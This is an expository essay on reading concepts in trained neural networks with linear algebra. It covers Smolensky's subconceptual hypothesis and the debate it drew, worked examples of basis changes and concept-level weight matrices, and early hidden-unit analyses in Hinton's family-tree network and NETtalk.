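# Reading concepts in trained neural networks with linear algebra

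## What is a network state, and what is a concept-level description of it?

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple elements joined by connections of adjustable strength. Its designers adjust the connections on examples until the outputs are right, rather than writing rules for what it should do. The network works entirely in numbers. A large language model holds thousands of numbers for every word it processes, and most of them don't individually correspond to anything people have a name for. Linear algebra, the mathematics of lists of numbers and of maps between such lists, provides ways to rewrite them as new numbers that do correspond to concepts such as "vowel" or "animal". Researchers have tried this since the 1980s. Much of the recent work assumes some form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction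 in the space of its possible states.

### Units, weights and states

Each element, or *unit*, has a number called its *activation*, and each connection has a number called its *weight*. To compute a unit's activation, the network multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, such as a threshold that gives 1 for sums above 4 and 0 otherwise. With this threshold, if the incoming activations are 3 and 1 and the weights are 2 and −1, the sum is 5 and the activation is 1.

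In the simplest design, the units are arranged in layers. The input layer receives values from outside the network, each later layer computes its values from the layer before, and the last layer gives the output. The units between the input and output layers are called *hidden units*. Training runs the network on examples with known answers and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, points out that the examples specify the inputs and outputs, but nothing specifies the value of a hidden unit. Training determines each hidden unit's role, so anyone who wants to know that role has to look for it afterwards.

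In a *recurrent network*, the hidden activations feed back into the hidden units at the next step. If $h_t$ is the list of hidden activations at step $t$ and $x_{t+1}$ is the next input, then $h_{t+1} = f(Wh_t + Ux_{t+1})$, where $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights and $f$ is the nonlinear function. A recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word therefore carries traces of the earlier words in $h$. A *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes a second list, partly from the residual streams of other tokens, and adds it to the first.

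The *state* of a group of units is the list of their activations at one moment. This list is a vector. For two units, it is a point on a plane with one axis per unit, and for 4,000 units, it is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, where the same arithmetic applies.

### Why a concept need not have its own unit

The obvious way to represent concepts in a network is to give each its own unit, such as one for chimpanzees and one for onions. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call this a local representation. They recommend distributed representations, in which each concept corresponds to a pattern of activation over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts.

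Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the collection in which that chapter appeared, describes a small network that learned to add two numbers between 0 and 3, written in binary, using three hidden units. After 3,020 presentations of each input, the first unit came on when the sum was below two, the second when the sum was below four, and the third when both numbers were even. The text calls the second unit's conditions "more complex", but the activations it lists fit the below-four rule exactly. Each unit is easy to interpret, but no single unit stands for a sum of one. That sum corresponds to the pattern on, on, off, which appears for both 0 + 1 and 1 + 0. The pattern off, on, off appears for every way of making three and also for 1 + 1, and direct connections from input to output distinguish these cases.

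According to the same chapter, units this easy to interpret are the exception, especially when a network has more hidden units than its task requires. The pattern over the hidden units is then what matters.

### Smolensky's three levels

Smolensky wanted to know at what level one can state exact laws for such a system. At the *neural level* the parts are neurons and synapses, at the *subconceptual level* they are units and weights, and at the *conceptual level* they are the concepts that people consciously use to describe the task. Smolensky warned against taking units for neurons, because the units of a typical model have no location in space and exchange a single type of signal, while cortical neurons exchange many types and combine them in intricate ways. A purely artificial network has no neural level, and nothing below the units affects what it does.

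"Dynamics" means the rule by which a state changes, and this rule differs at each level. For a brain, it would be equations of motion for quantities such as membrane potentials, but Smolensky complained that neuroscience mostly had wiring diagrams instead. For units, it is the activation rule given above, applied across the network, and in an artificial network that rule is known exactly. (A separate rule changes the weights during training, but they are fixed in a trained network.) *Conceptual-level dynamics* would be the rule by which the amount of each concept in a state changes from step to step or from layer to layer.

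An analyst has to derive that last rule from the units, because no designer builds it in. Smolensky's central hypothesis is that for intuitive processes the rule will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. Roughly, the reasoning is that a conventional program performs complicated operations on symbols with simple meanings, whereas a network has only simple operations, so the complexity has to be in the meanings. These meanings are patterns over many units, and whole patterns interact in complicated ways. This gives a reason to expect inexact laws but doesn't prove that they are inexact, and Smolensky says that the article formulates the approach without arguing for its scientific merit. The article also makes an exception for purely linear networks, where the laws for patterns have the same form as the laws for units.

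An example in the article shows how well an inexact description can predict a network's state. Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton built a network of 40 units for features of rooms, such as having a ceiling or containing a toilet, with weights computed from people's descriptions of imagined rooms. When the units for "ceiling" and "oven" are fixed on, the network settles into a state where the units for coffee cup and coffee pot are on and those for fireplace and computer are off. The network has no unit for "kitchen", but someone who described the state as "a kitchen" would predict all four correctly. Smolensky still regards such descriptions as approximate, perhaps "merely metaphorical", because the inference depends on all the weights at once.

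### Inner products and projections

We need a way to measure along a direction to say how much of a concept a state contains. Michael Jordan's chapter in Rumelhart and McClelland introduces the mathematics for this kind of network.

The *inner product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so $(3,1)\cdot(1,1) = 3 + 1 = 4$. The length of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself, so $(1,1)$ has length $\sqrt{2}$. Dividing the inner product of two vectors by both their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them. If the inner product is zero, the vectors are perpendicular, or *orthogonal*. Dividing the inner product by only the second vector's length gives the *projection* of the first vector onto the second. The projection of the state $(3,1)$ onto the direction $(1,1)$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$, about 2.83, which is how far the state extends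 along that direction.

A unit's weighted sum is an inner product, $u = w \cdot v$, where $v$ lists the incoming activations and $w$ the weights, so the weights can be drawn as an arrow in the same space as the inputs. Among inputs of equal length, the sum is largest for the one pointing in the same direction as the arrow, zero for those at right angles to it, and negative for those at more than a right angle to it. A threshold on the sum divides the space along a line perpendicular to the arrow.

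This explains an effect that Hinton and colleagues describe, in which teaching a distributed network that chimpanzees like onions also changes its answer about gorillas. Suppose the chimpanzee pattern is $(2,1)$, the gorilla pattern is $(1,2)$, and training adds a tenth of the chimpanzee pattern to the weights of an "onions" unit. The unit's weighted sum rises by 0.5 for chimpanzees and by 0.4 for gorillas, because the two patterns overlap. The sum does not change for anything with the pattern $(1,-2)$.

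### Changing the axes

A *linear combination* of vectors is the sum of those vectors after each is multiplied by a number. All the linear combinations of a set of vectors form a *subspace*, such as a line or a plane through the origin. If no vector in the set is a linear combination of the others, the set is *linearly independent*, and each state in the subspace can be written as a combination of its vectors in exactly one way. A linearly independent set whose combinations fill the whole space is a *basis*, and the multipliers that produce a state are its *coordinates* in that basis. A state's unit activations are its coordinates in one of infinitely many possible bases.

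Jordan works through the state $(2,1)$ with the new basis vectors $(1,-1)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$. One copy of the first plus two of the second gives $(2,1)$, so the new coordinates are $(1,2)$. In general, if the basis vectors are the columns of a matrix $Y$, the new coordinates of a state $v$ are $Y^{-1}v$, where the inverse $Y^{-1}$ undoes what $Y$ does. If the basis vectors stood for concepts, this would convert the subconceptual description into the conceptual one without losing or adding information.

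In this example, projecting the state onto $(1,-1)$ gives a coefficient of $1/2$, although the state's coordinate for that vector is $1$. They differ because the two basis vectors are not perpendicular, so the projection also includes a contribution from the other vector. In general, projection coefficients and coordinates agree only when the basis vectors are perpendicular.

### Matrices as maps

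Each unit in a layer has its own list of weights. If these lists form the rows of a *matrix* $W$, the weighted sums for the whole layer are $u = Wv$. Each row shows what one unit responds to. The output $u$ is also the sum of the columns of $W$, each multiplied by the activation of the corresponding input unit. A matrix thus maps one space of states to another.

Such maps are *linear*, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output, and the response to a sum of two inputs is the sum of the two responses. A linear system's responses to a basis therefore determine its response to every input, which Jordan calls "an extremely important defining property". Suppose a two-unit layer turns $(1,0)$ into $(2,1)$ and $(0,1)$ into $(1,2)$. Then it must turn $(3,1)$ into three times the first response plus the second, which is $(7,5)$. Any basis works, including one made of concepts rather than single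 units.

Two linear layers in a row can be replaced by one. If the first layer multiplies by $N$ and the second by $M$, then $u = M(Nv) = (MN)v$, so the single matrix $MN$ gives the same output. To get each entry of $MN$, we multiply the weights along each route from one input to one output, then add the results. For example, let $N$ be the layer just described, and let $M$ swap the two numbers and double the new first one. The two layers turn $(3,1)$ into $(7,5)$ and then $(10,7)$, while the matrix with rows $(2,4)$ and $(2,1)$ turns $(3,1)$ into $(10,7)$ in one step. The same argument applies to any number of linear layers, so a deep network can compute more than a shallow one only because it applies a nonlinear function between layers.

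The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent. A matrix with columns $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ has rank 1, so every output lies on one line. It maps the input $(2,-1)$ to zero, so two states that differ by $(2,-1)$ produce the same output, and a later layer that receives only this output cannot recover the difference.

### Eigenvectors, singular values and principal components

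The layer that turns $(3,1)$ into $(7,5)$ also turns $(1,1)$ into $(3,3)$ and leaves $(1,-1)$ unchanged. A vector that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses is an *eigenvector*, and the factor is its *eigenvalue*, here 3 for $(1,1)$ and 1 for $(1,-1)$. With these two vectors as the basis, the state $(3,1)$ is two copies of the first plus one of the second. The layer turns this into six copies of the first and one of the second, which is $(7,5)$. In this basis the layer just multiplies each amount by its eigenvalue, whereas in unit coordinates each new number depends on both old ones. As Jordan puts it, once the eigenvectors and eigenvalues are known "we can throw away the matrix".

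Not every matrix has real eigenvectors. A quarter-turn of the plane changes the direction of every vector, and its eigenvalues are complex numbers. A matrix between layers of different sizes has no eigenvectors at all, because its input and output lie in different spaces.

Every matrix has a *singular value decomposition*, or SVD. It finds perpendicular input directions that the matrix sends to perpendicular output directions, with a strength, the *singular value*, for each pair. The matrix $M$ above sends $(0,1)$ to $(2,0)$, with strength 2, and $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, with strength 1. Jordan describes a learning rule that builds a matrix from pairs of patterns. Given perpendicular input patterns of length one and a desired output for each, the rule makes one matrix per pair and adds them up, and the sum maps every input to its desired output without error. SVD does the reverse, finding a set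 of pairs from a finished matrix, but these may not be the pairs used in training.

*Principal component analysis*, or PCA, is applied to recorded states instead of weights. It finds the direction along which the states vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most of what remains, and so on. For the four states $(2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, the first component is $(1,1)$, with 80 per cent of the variance, and the second is $(1,-1)$, with the other 20 per cent. PCA uses only variance, so its components need not correspond to concepts, and a direction with little variance can affect the network's output more than one with a lot.

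### Predicting the next state

If $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ in the two-unit example stood for concepts, the conceptual-level dynamics would follow a simple rule in which the amount of the first concept triples and the amount of the second stays the same. Now suppose the network also has a ceiling of 6 on activations, a kind of nonlinearity Jordan discusses. From the state $(1,0)$, the network still arrives at $(2,1)$, as the rule predicts. From $(3,1)$, the rule predicts $(7,5)$, but the ceiling limits the first unit to 6, so the network arrives at $(6,5)$. This state has 5.5 of the first concept and 0.5 of the second, so the amount of the second has halved, which the rule does not account for.

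Both cases use the same concepts and the same exact change of basis, and only the prediction fails. Even apt labels on directions can't be used to predict anything without a rule for how the amount of each concept changes. A description in concepts is therefore only as useful as that rule is for predicting what the network does next, over a stated range of states and with a stated error.

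## When do concepts follow the same laws as units?

When the patterns that stand for concepts are eigenvectors of a network's weight matrix, the amount of each concept changes independently of the others. Few concepts are likely to meet this condition. Usually the network's response to one concept's pattern includes some of another's, so the concepts affect each other. Smolensky held that in most of the nonlinear networks people find interesting, these interactions only approximately follow rules as simple as those for units. He made an exception of purely linear networks, where they follow such rules exactly. He referred readers to his 1986 chapter, *Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models*, in the second volume of Rumelhart and McClelland's collection, for the details.

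### Weights between concepts

Take a linear recurrent network with no outside input, so that the activations at the next step are $u' = Wu$. Pick as many concept patterns as there are units, all linearly independent, and make them the columns of a matrix $P$. Every state is then $u = Pc$, where $c$ lists the amount of each concept. One step later the same holds, so $u' = Pc'$. Substituting both into $u' = Wu$ gives $Pc' = WPc$, and multiplying by $P^{-1}$ gives

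$$c' = (P^{-1}WP)\,c.$$

We call the matrix in brackets $M$. From right to left, $P$ turns concept amounts into activations, $W$ takes the network one step forward, and $P^{-1}$ turns the result back into concept amounts. Each entry of $M$ gives the effect of one concept on the amount of another at the next step, just as each entry of $W$ gives the effect of one unit on another. The first concept excites the second if the entry is positive and inhibits it if the entry is negative.

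Suppose there are two units with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix},$$

and two concepts, A with the pattern $(1,1)$ and B with the pattern $(1,-1)$. The network turns $(1,1)$ into $(1,1)$, so A reproduces itself. It turns $(1,-1)$ into $(0.8,-0.4)$, which is 0.2 of A plus 0.6 of B. These two results are the columns of the concept matrix:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

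B decays by 40 per cent at each step and excites A with a weight of 0.2, while A has no effect on B. The match holds for any number of steps. For example, applying $M$ ten times gives the same result as running the units for ten steps and then converting the result to concepts.

Smolensky calls the two levels *isomorphic* in this case, meaning that their laws have the same form and their states correspond one to one. A network with a single unit for A, a single unit for B and the weights in $M$ would go through exactly the same concept amounts. Someone who recorded only those amounts could not tell which network had produced them.

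Feldman and others at Rochester built networks with one unit per concept, in which activation spreads between related ideas. Smolensky thought these networks inadequate for complex tasks such as answering questions or judging grammar, but he granted that they had been of considerable value. They may have been valuable because, according to the algebra, a network of concept units can approximately describe a distributed network, with the entries of $M$ as its weights.

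### Damage to a single unit

The concepts follow the same laws as the units, but a single unit does not correspond to a single concept. In the example, silencing the second unit, so that its activation is always zero, changes a state of pure A, $(1,1)$, into $(1,0)$, which is half of A plus half of B.

It also changes the rules. With the second unit silent, the concept matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.5 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

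All four weights between concepts have changed, and A now excites B, which it did not affect before. Someone who knew only the concept amounts would see changes everywhere and have no reason to suspect that they came from one place.

The disturbance is milder in larger networks. Suppose there are 64 units and 64 perpendicular concept patterns, each made of entries of 1 and −1. Silencing one unit leaves each concept with 63/64 of its original amount and changes each of the other 63 by plus or minus 1/64 of that amount. No concept disappears, but each gets slightly noisier. This kind of effect is why damage experiments interested Smolensky. He cites Sejnowski and Rosenberg's studies of NETtalk, a network that converts text to speech, as evidence about how complex networks in general degrade, whether or not NETtalk resembles a brain.

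### A floor at zero

Like damage, the nonlinear function in an ordinary network acts on each unit separately. Suppose the two-unit network replaces every negative weighted sum with zero. If it starts from pure B, with activations $(1,-1)$ set from outside, the weighted sums are $(0.8,-0.4)$ as before, but the activations become $(0.8,0)$. That state contains 0.4 of A and 0.4 of B, whereas $M$ predicts 0.2 and 0.6.

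Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts of A and B that $M$ predicts. The weighted sums of the two units are then $a+b$ and $a-b$. When $b$ is larger than $a$, the second sum is negative and is replaced with zero. If the first sum is positive, this leaves both concepts with the average of their predicted amounts, $(a+b)/2$. A rule of the same form as the one for units would instead set a concept to zero when its amount is negative, which would have left 0.2 and 0.6 unchanged.

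Perhaps a better choice of concepts would fix this. Let $f$ be the nonlinear function, applied to each unit separately, so that $u' = f(Wu)$. In concept terms this becomes

$$c' = P^{-1}f(PMc).$$

For concepts to follow the same kind of law as units, this must equal $f(Mc)$. If the weighted sums can take any values, then $f(Px) = Pf(x)$ must hold for every list of amounts $x$, which means it makes no difference whether the function acts on the concepts or on the units.

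Two tests determine which patterns let concepts follow the same floor at zero as units. First, let $x$ contain one concept with amount 1 and nothing else. The floor leaves $x$ unchanged, so it must also leave the concept's pattern unchanged, which means the pattern has no negative activations. Now let $x$ contain 1 of one concept and −1 of another. Applying the floor to these amounts removes the negative one and leaves the pattern of the positive concept. The network must get the same pattern when it subtracts the second pattern from the first and then applies the floor to the units. This fails if some unit is active in both patterns, because the subtraction lowers that unit's activation. So no two concepts can share an active unit. If there are as many independent concepts as units, each concept must have exactly one unit to itself.

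The only concepts that obey the units' law are therefore the units themselves, perhaps reordered and rescaled. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at 1 and −1, a concept can be a unit with its sign flipped, but not a rescaled unit or a mixture of units. In a purely linear network the law has the same form in every basis, so the nonlinear function makes the basis of single units special.

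### Whether the concepts form a basis

Deriving $M$ requires a complete set of concepts. Smolensky's room network has 40 units, so describing all its states exactly would take 40 linearly independent patterns, and room types such as "bathroom" and "office" are unlikely to include that many. With fewer concepts than dimensions, a state is $Pc$ plus a remainder that no concept covers, and the remainder can affect the concepts at the next step.

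A short list of concepts can still have an exact law of its own if the network turns every combination of them into another combination of them. In the linear example, a list containing only A meets this condition because A produces only A, but a list containing only B does not, because B produces some A after one step.

Jay Rueckl, a psychologist at Harvard, made a related objection in one of the commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed with the 1988 article. He was responding to a proposal to make symbols "fuzzy", so that a symbol's strength would correspond to the degree to which its pattern is present. Rueckl replied that one must also know which parts of the pattern are present. The states $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ show the problem, since both contain 1 of A, but the linear network turns them into states with 1.2 and 0.8 of A. An analyst who tracks only A sees two identical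 situations with different outcomes. Tracking B as well distinguishes them, because the amounts of B are 1 and −1. Rueckl's objection therefore applies to any list of concepts that leaves out something the network uses, but not to a complete basis.

Having more concepts than units causes a different problem, because the same state can then be made from different mixtures of concepts. If we add a concept C with the pattern $(1,0)$ to the example, the state $(1,0)$ can be one C, half of A plus half of B, or any of infinitely many other mixtures. The amount of A then has no definite value without a rule for choosing one mixture.

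Even with the right number of patterns, someone has to work out which concept each pattern represents, and Smolensky admitted that there was no systematic way to do this. Modellers mostly borrowed features from existing theories. Rumelhart and McClelland's model of English past tenses, for example, represents the word "go" as a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Smolensky hoped for two better methods. One was to analyse the representations that hidden units learn, and the other was to infer representations from human behaviour, as psychologists already did when they turned people's similarity judgements into vectors.

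The derivation also uses the same $P$ before and after the step. Smolensky believed the pattern for a concept depends on its context, so coffee in a cup has a different pattern from coffee in a can. If so, no single $P$ applies throughout, and the derivation fails.

### How close to linear is "quasi-linear"?

Smolensky calls a network *quasi-linear* if it applies a nonlinear function to each weighted sum, as networks usually do. He gives two reasons to expect concepts in such a network to follow roughly the same laws as units. The information specific to the network's task is in the weights, which belong to the linear part, and learning generally changes only those weights.

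Both points are true of most networks, but neither limits the size of the error, which depends on how much the nonlinear function bends over the range of sums that occur. If tanh replaces the floor in the example, the error is small for small inputs, because tanh is almost straight near zero. Starting from a tenth of B, $M$ predicts 0.02 of A and 0.06 of B, both correct to within half a per cent. Starting from three times B, $M$ predicts 0.6 of A and 1.8 of B, while the network produces about 0.08 and 0.91. The proportions are also wrong, since the predicted amount of A is a third of the amount of B and the true amount is about a twelfth.

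Smolensky is right that in some senses the higher level approximately obeys similar laws, but how closely it does so depends on the state. A purely linear network can compute very little, so the nonlinear function is needed, yet $M$ is least reliable in the states where that function contributes most to the computation.

### Errors over many steps

A good prediction of one step can still lead to a bad prediction of the tenth. The table continues the example with a floor at zero, starting from pure B. Each pair gives the amounts of A and B.

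| Step | Predicted by $M$ | Network with floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.32, 0.36 | 0.48, 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.392, 0.216 | 0.528, 0.144 |
| Eventually | 0.5, 0 | 0.6, 0 |

The floor changes the state only at the first step. After that, both weighted sums are positive, and $M$ describes every change exactly. The prediction still ends up with too little of A, because this network preserves A, so the error from the first step remains.

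Other networks do much worse. Suppose the weights rotate the plane by a quarter turn, so that $(1,0)$ becomes $(0,1)$ and then $(-1,0)$. A linear network with these weights keeps rotating its state forever. With a floor at zero, the first step matches the linear prediction exactly. The second step gives $(0,0)$, where the network stays, so checking the first step would not reveal the failure.

It is also possible for the path to be complicated and the destination simple. Riley and Smolensky built a network that answers questions about one small electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistor increases. Some of its units record whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each of the others, which Smolensky calls knowledge atoms, stands for a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. No unit contains Ohm's law, which relates current,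 voltage and resistance. The network's knowledge of it is spread over many atoms. (The designers built this knowledge in, so the network is no evidence about what training produces.)

A question fixes the values of some units, and the rest then update hundreds of times, with randomness that gradually shrinks to zero. This process searches for the state with the highest *harmony*, a number that measures how well a state satisfies all the connections together. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network provably reaches the correct answer, and Ohm's law describes the final state exactly, although the individual steps follow no such law. With less time, the network is more likely to stop at a wrong answer. Given contradictory information, it settles on a state that satisfies as many of the circuit laws as possible, which may mean violating Ohm's law.

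### Smolensky's conclusion

These cases are the background to Smolensky's *subconceptual level hypothesis* about intuitive processes. It covers skilled behaviour that doesn't consist of consciously following rules, such as perception, fluent speech and practised movement. He proposes that "complete, formal, and precise" descriptions of such behaviour are generally tractable only at the level of units. The circuit laws, for example, describe the network imprecisely because they hold only under idealisations such as unlimited time.

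The hypothesis doesn't cover conscious rule-following. Smolensky expected that a network could one day memorise verbal rules and carry them out one by one, and that a description in terms of concepts would then be reasonably precise.

If a system follows exact laws at one level, its behaviour at that level can be predicted without looking at the levels below. A programmer can predict what a program will do without knowing how the chip works, because the program and the machine code match exactly. Smolensky argues that concepts and units don't match exactly, and compares them to classical and quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics gives good answers about large objects under ordinary conditions, while quantum mechanics accurately describes what those objects are made of and explains why the classical answers are good. He says a theory of networks should likewise determine when a description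 in concepts is valid, and why. The circuit network looks "Newtonian" when the problems are well posed and time is plentiful, but other conditions show that "it's really been a quantum system all along".

The comparison fits the circuit network well but the linear network badly. In the linear network, the description in terms of concepts is exact, and it stays exact when conditions change.

### The debate over levels

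Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields raised the sharpest objection. They argued that, with a fixed mapping from patterns to concepts and an exact rule for the units, one can calculate the behaviour of the concepts as precisely as one likes, if one is willing to take the time. In their view, Smolensky had treated a practical point about how long the computation takes as a matter of principle.

The formula $c' = P^{-1}f(PMc)$ supports them, because it is a complete, formal and precise law about concept amounts. For two units it also yields the short rule about averages. But with a floor on each of 40 units, there are up to $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, combinations of units at the floor and units above it, and each combination has its own matrix of weights between concepts. In practice one would convert the amounts to activations, run the units and convert back, which is simulating the units and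 translating the inputs and outputs. Smolensky's hypothesis does say "tractable", so it holds if it means only that an exact law about concepts is impractical to use. If it means that no such law exists, it is false wherever there is a fixed basis of concepts. Dietrich and Fields concluded that Smolensky must be denying that any fixed mapping is possible, and his view of coffee suggests that he was.

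They also asked why the same reasoning wouldn't make the description in units only an approximation of the neurons, and the neurons only an approximation of their chemistry. The question is fair for a brain but not for an artificial network, which has no neural level.

However, an exact rule for units doesn't guarantee a usable prediction. Walter Freeman, who studied smell in small mammals at Berkeley, agreed with Smolensky's hypothesis provided that "precise" refers to the equations and not to their solutions. His equations reproduced the electrical waves he recorded from brains, but he reported that he could predict the model's detailed output no better than the brain's.

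Several commentators thought that Smolensky had conflated separate distinctions. Alan Prince and Steven Pinker pointed out that how coarse a description is doesn't determine whether it is exact. The linear network supports their point, since its coarse description is exact. The philosopher Carol Cleland added that the finest description of a result may not be the one that explains it. She borrowed an example from Hilary Putnam, in which a square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through a square hole an inch wide but not through a round hole an inch across. The explanation is that the peg and board are rigid, and only the square hole is big enough. Cleland argued that the laws of particles would not explain this result even if one could deduce it from them.

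The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine asked what it could mean for a theory of symbols to be "approximately" true. They argued that if networks contain no symbols with parts, and no operations that respond to those parts, such a theory is right at most about the inputs and outputs, and its explanations are "fantasy". If the parts do affect the processing, the network simply implements the symbolic theory.

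Part of the difficulty is that "conceptual level" covered both graded amounts of concepts, like those in $c$, and discrete symbols that rules combine. Weights between concepts can be approximately correct numerically, but it is harder to call a rule for rearranging symbols approximately correct. Smolensky later distinguished symbolic, vectorial and neural levels of description.

William Bechtel, a philosopher at Georgia State, distinguished two relations that a higher level of description can have to a lower one. The higher level may describe the same thing more abstractly, or it may describe a whole whose parts the lower level describes. Bechtel thought that concepts and units were related in the second way, because interactions among units produce roughly stable patterns. A description in concepts then has its own subject, and work on units should lead people to revise it rather than discard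 it. On this view, Smolensky's hypothesis applies to the concepts that psychologists had in 1988 but may not apply to improved ones. The linear network is an example of the first relation, since $u$ and $Pc$ are the same state written in two ways.

Dan Lloyd, a philosopher at Trinity College in Hartford, also left open the possibility that a neat model at the conceptual level might someday emerge. He thought finding one should be the field's central aim, and he called for new uses of "the analytic tools of linear algebra" to interpret networks.

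The psychologist Gregory Stone treated levels of description as practical choices. His example was an experiment by Reeves and Sperling in which people shifted their attention to a rapid stream of digits and then reported the first four in order. One model scored each digit by how early it seemed to come. It fitted the answers very well, but it needed many parameters and explained nothing. A second model, in which attention opens gradually, like a gate, so the earliest digits register weakly, produced nearly the same scores from fewer assumptions. Grossberg and Stone then connected that model to a general account of short-term memory at the level of units. Each description did something the others couldn't, and Stone saw no reason to call any one of them the correct level.

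Stephen Stich, a philosopher at San Diego, argued that if the accurate laws are all about units, the mental symbols of earlier theories may not exist. When scientists give up a theory, they sometimes keep its objects, as astronomers kept the planets after Copernicus, and sometimes drop them, as physicists dropped caloric, the fluid that was supposed to be heat. For Stich, the choice depends on whether anything in the new theory can be identified with the old object. Smolensky resists Stich's conclusion about mental symbols in his article, writing that successful lower-level theories generally enrich higher-level ones and explain where those succeed and fail.

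Stich expected networks to fail the test. Suppose a network answers yes when asked whether the hippie touched the debutante, and its trainers then teach it to answer no. He predicted that weights would change all over the network, and that no stable group of elements would represent the proposition both before and after retraining. The first prediction doesn't establish the second, because retraining could change every entry of $W$, and with it the weights between concepts in $M$, while leaving the patterns in $P$ where they were. We can find out whether trained networks have such stable patterns only by examining their hidden units.

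## What did the first analyses of hidden units find?

When Stich raised his doubt about stable patterns in 1988, there was already some evidence against it. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on family relationships and found that some of its hidden units sorted people by nationality, generation and branch of the family, although the training data contained no labels for these features. Over the next decade researchers looked inside networks that pronounced words, recognised sonar echoes and predicted the next word of a sentence. These networks were too big to read one unit at a time, so they began to measure distances and directions among states of the whole hidden layer.

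### Hinton's family trees

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) trained a network on facts from two family trees of the same shape, one with twelve English people and one with twelve Italians. Each fact links a person, a relationship and a second person. Given "Colin" and "has-aunt", for example, the network should turn on the output units for his two aunts.

The input layer has 24 units for people and 12 for relationships, and exactly one unit in each group is on at a time. Each group feeds six hidden units of its own. These twelve units feed a central layer of twelve, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds the 24 output units, one for each person. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, and after 1,500 passes it got all 100 right.

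This design makes the first hidden units easy to interpret. When Colin's unit is the only active one in its group, a hidden unit's weighted sum is the weight from Colin's unit plus a constant that is the same for everyone. The 24 weights into a hidden unit therefore show how it responds to each of the 24 people.

The first of the six "person" units mainly distinguishes the English from the Italians. The second encodes generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and the sixth encodes the branch of the family. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes the same units and notes that these features are not explicit in the inputs or outputs, which have a separate unit for each person.

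Most of the other units ignore nationality, so the pattern for an English person is very similar to the pattern for the Italian in the same position. The network can therefore use the same weights for both trees. Because the patterns overlap, the network also slightly activates the output for the correct person's counterpart in the other family.

None of the six units that represent the first person encodes that person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He explains that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman, so the first person's sex adds nothing. One of the six "relationship" units only predicts the sex of the answer. The first person's sex would have been useful if the relationships had included "spouse". An analyst looking only for familiar concepts would have expected a unit for sex and might not have thought to look for one for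 branch of the family.

Hinton also explained how such features could produce answers. A unit might turn on when the first person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, and then activate "old" in the answer. He called this a *micro-inference*, and it is a small piece of conceptual-level dynamics because it derives one feature from others. However, his published readings cover only the units next to the input. They show which features the network has, but not that the central layer combines them in this way.

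The network's answers on four facts left out of training give indirect evidence of what it learned. Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights, and it got all four right the first time and three the second. Direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have favored wrong answers, because the person in each test question had never occurred with the correct answer in training but had occurred with others. The network must have learned something more general, although eight answers are too few to show how reliably it generalizes.

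Hinton also made the weights easier to read with *weight decay*, which shrank each weight by 0.2 per cent after every update so that only useful weights stayed large. Without it, the network reached negligible error after 573 passes. Even in a network trained to be easy to read, a feature can be split between two units, because weight decay reduces the sum of squared weights, and two weights of $w/2$ have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of $w$.

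### Averages and trees in NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, built a much larger network, NETtalk, which takes a window of seven letters and gives the sound of the middle one. Each letter position has 29 input units, for a total of 203, and the network also has 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. The output units stand for features of speech, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate and where in the mouth the sound forms. The version they analysed had learned to give the right sound for 95 per cent of the letters in 1,000 common words.

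About a fifth of the hidden units were strongly active for any given input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities, so the researchers studied the pattern of activity across all 80 units. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat", they averaged the hidden states over all its occurrences. This gave 79 averages, each a point in an 80-dimensional space.

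They then used *hierarchical clustering*, which starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. They defined the distance between two clusters as the greatest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. The order of the merges forms a tree.

The top split in NETtalk's tree separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Below that, the vowels grouped mainly by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound.

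Clustering produces a tree from any set of points, whether or not they form groups. For example, given four points on a line at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3, the method first joins 0 with 1, then 2.1 with 3.3, and finally the two pairs. The tree has two branches, although the points are almost evenly spaced and the gap between the two pairs (1.1) is smaller than the gap within the second pair (1.2).

Sejnowski and Rosenberg got better evidence by training three networks from different random starting weights. The final weights were completely different, and no unit in one network could be matched with a unit in another, but the three trees were the same except for some details. The trees can be compared because they are built from distances between states, and shuffling a network's units changes its weight table but not those distances. If Stich's argument is that different weights imply different concepts,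 these networks are a counterexample, at least for vowels and consonants.

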